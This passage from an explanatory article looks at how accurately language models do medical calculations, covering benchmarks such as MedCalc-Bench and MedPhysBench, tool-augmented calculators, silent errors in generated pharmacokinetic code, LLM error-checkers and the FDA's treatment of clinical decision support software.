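With the right formula, the small Llama model scored far higher than GPT-4o did unaided, so access to the formula mattered more than the choice of model. The method helped less with questions that use scoring rules, such as adding a point if the patient has a certain disease. On those questions, GPT-4o scored 51.0 per cent with the new method but 62.2 per cent with just one worked example in the prompt. Applying scoring rules depends more on interpreting the patient's notes, which a formula can't do.

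MedCalc-Bench also shows how errors can get into reference answers. Language models helped write its answers, and a later audit, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), examined the resulting errors. Models trained on wrong answers can learn to repeat them. In one of the audit's experiments, a model's test accuracy varied between 62.6 and 71.4 per cent depending on which answers were used to train it.

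### Giving the model a tested calculator

Doctors often use online calculators instead of working out a score in their heads. In 2025, Goodell and colleagues gave language models calculators too, in a study of 48 medical calculations that ranged from liver transplant scores to stroke risk. Their account, *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, explains that most medical calculators are designed for people, so the team built a set that software could use.

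The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports that the error rate fell from 88 to 16 per cent for Llama-based systems and from 64 to 4.8 per cent for GPT-based ones when the models used calculators. Calculators also worked better than letting the models look up references or write programs. The review concludes that validated tools should do the computing, while language models choose the tool and explain the result.

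An error rate of 4.8 per cent is still about one in 21. If the calculators were correct, the remaining errors must have come from choosing the wrong one, entering the wrong values or misreporting the result. A hospital would need a check on the inputs, such as a screen showing the doctor each value and the sentence in the notes it came from.

People have to build and maintain a calculator for every task. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, had a language model do this in advance:

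1. GPT-5.5 turned published rules into a small program for each of 55 calculators.
2. The system ran each program on eight past cases with known answers. If any answer was wrong, the model could revise the program, up to four times.
3. The system stored the finished program and reused it for every patient.
4. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, read each patient's notes and filled in the inputs.

The system got 86.73 per cent of 1,100 test cases right. Models that did everything in one response did worse. The best of those given one worked example scored 24 percentage points lower, and a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the whole task scored 17 points lower. The smaller model extracted 97.47 per cent of the inputs correctly, but the calculators need about six inputs each. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all six right would be 0.9747⁶, or 86 per cent, which is close to the system's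 overall score. This rough estimate suggests that most of the remaining errors come from reading the notes, where Zhong and colleagues also found many failures.

The researchers warn that eight random cases may not exercise every part of a program. If a rule applies to one patient in twenty, the chance that none of the eight cases involves it is 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent. A program missing that rule could pass every test and make the same error for every patient the rule applies to. Designers of takeoff software avoid this by putting test points on both sides of each bend in a chart, and a hospital could choose its test cases the same way.

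### Programs that run but give wrong numbers

*Silent numerical failures in large language model–generated pharmacokinetic simulation code* (Omote, 2026) examines programming mistakes that are easy to miss because the program still runs. Its benchmark tests code written by language models for the Marsh propofol model against the criteria for validating target-controlled infusion.

A small example shows why such failures are hard to notice. Suppose a program swaps the Marsh model's constants for propofol moving from the central compartment to the fast one (0.112 per minute) and back (0.055). The pump equations then give these rates for a target of 3 micrograms per millilitre:

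| Time | Correct rate (mg/kg/h) | Rate with the constants swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the first dose | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 minutes | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| After a very long infusion | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The first dose is also correct, because it doesn't depend on either constant. A tester who checked only the first dose and the final rate would find nothing wrong, but for the first ten minutes the patient would receive about a fifth less propofol than the target requires. All the wrong rates are plausible, so a hard limit on the dose wouldn't stop them.

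Models can also make mistakes when they copy numbers into a program. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model has to copy a list of long decimal numbers exactly into a program. The researchers point out that a small change or omission in something like a calibration table can go unnoticed because the program still runs.

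The easiest remedy is to keep the model from copying the table. The program can read the hospital's own file instead, and a conventional program can check that the file hasn't changed. A person still has to confirm that the code looks up the right row.

### Results with models from 2026

Newer models are much better at calculation. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 of them on the work of medical physicists, who calculate radiation doses and check one another's results. The questions supply the measurements, but the model must know parts of the standard procedures. An ordinary program, not a language model, grades the answers, usually allowing an error of 0.5 to 2 per cent.

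The best four models scored between 99.3 and 100 per cent, and the weakest scored 33.3. Together, the best four had nine answers marked wrong out of roughly 1,800 to 2,400. Three of the nine had misplaced decimal points that made a radiation dose wrong by a factor of ten. Such errors are rare, at about one in every 600 to 800 answers, but large enough that a limit on plausible values could catch them.

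Smaller errors can be harder to catch and much more frequent. Suppose a physicist has calibrated a treatment machine for a point 101.5 centimetres from the radiation source, but the tumour is at 100 centimetres. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so the tumour receives

(101.5 / 100)² = 1.03

times the calibrated dose. The physicist has to reduce the machine's setting accordingly, or the patient receives 3 per cent too much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out this correction in 19 of 20 calculations that needed it. With more computation for reasoning, it still left it out in 14. As with the consistent opioid ratios, repeating the question wouldn't reliably reveal the mistake.

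Four of the nine answers marked wrong followed an official report on radiation shielding more closely than the test did, or settled a point that the test left open. Nusrat had compared the reference program with a second one on 60,000 calculations, and the two agreed almost perfectly. But both programs followed the same written specification, which departed from the report, so the comparison verified only the programs. The error in the specification was found by reading the report, after the models had taken the test.

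These scores don't carry over directly to opioid doses. MedPhysBench gives the model a tidy list of inputs, and most of its questions have an established procedure. A doctor who asks about a rotation may supply incomplete notes and leave the model to choose between conflicting tables.

### Language models as checkers

A hospital could also keep calculating doses as it does now and use a language model to look for mistakes. MedPhysBench tests this by showing the model either a colleague's full worksheet or only the final result. Half of the calculations contain a deliberate error.

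Five models caught at least 96.7 per cent of the errors, most of which were large, and raised false alarms on at most 4 per cent of the correct calculations. In practice far fewer than half of all calculations are wrong, which makes false alarms more of a problem. If 10 in 1,000 were wrong, a checker that caught 97 per cent of them and raised false alarms on 4 per cent of the rest would produce about 10 real alarms and 40 false ones. Staff might start ignoring the alarms if four out of five were false. Nusrat estimates that at most 9 per cent of alarms from some of the weaker models would be real when those models were given only the result.

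A model that can do a calculation correctly may also miss a mistake in someone else's version of it. In a smaller test with 20 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 applied the distance correction every time it did the calculation itself. When it saw only a colleague's result, it accepted 6 of 20 that lacked the correction. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but was one of three models that accepted at least 16 of 20 faulty worksheets.

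It would be safer to have the model calculate the dose without seeing the colleague's answer, then have a conventional program compare the two numbers. If Opus 5.5's own calculations were otherwise correct, the comparison would have caught all 20 errors. It still wouldn't catch a wrong input used in both calculations, which is why professional radiotherapy guidance calls for independent data as well as an independent method.

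### How the FDA treats dosing software

In the United States, a 2016 law called the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional, rather than a patient.
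- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. Under the revision, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could matter for dosing software, which often returns a single number.

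The independent review condition is easiest to meet with a supplied table or a tested calculator. A pharmacist can compare the ratio with the hospital's table, check the inputs and repeat the arithmetic. A language model working alone can also show a ratio and a calculation, but those steps may not lead to the dose it recommends, as in Claude's answer about the child on dialysis.

A chatbot sold to tell patients how much of a drug to take would not qualify for the exemption, because it doesn't support a health professional. An insulin controller that changes the dose by itself would not qualify either, because nobody reviews each dose before the pump delivers it.
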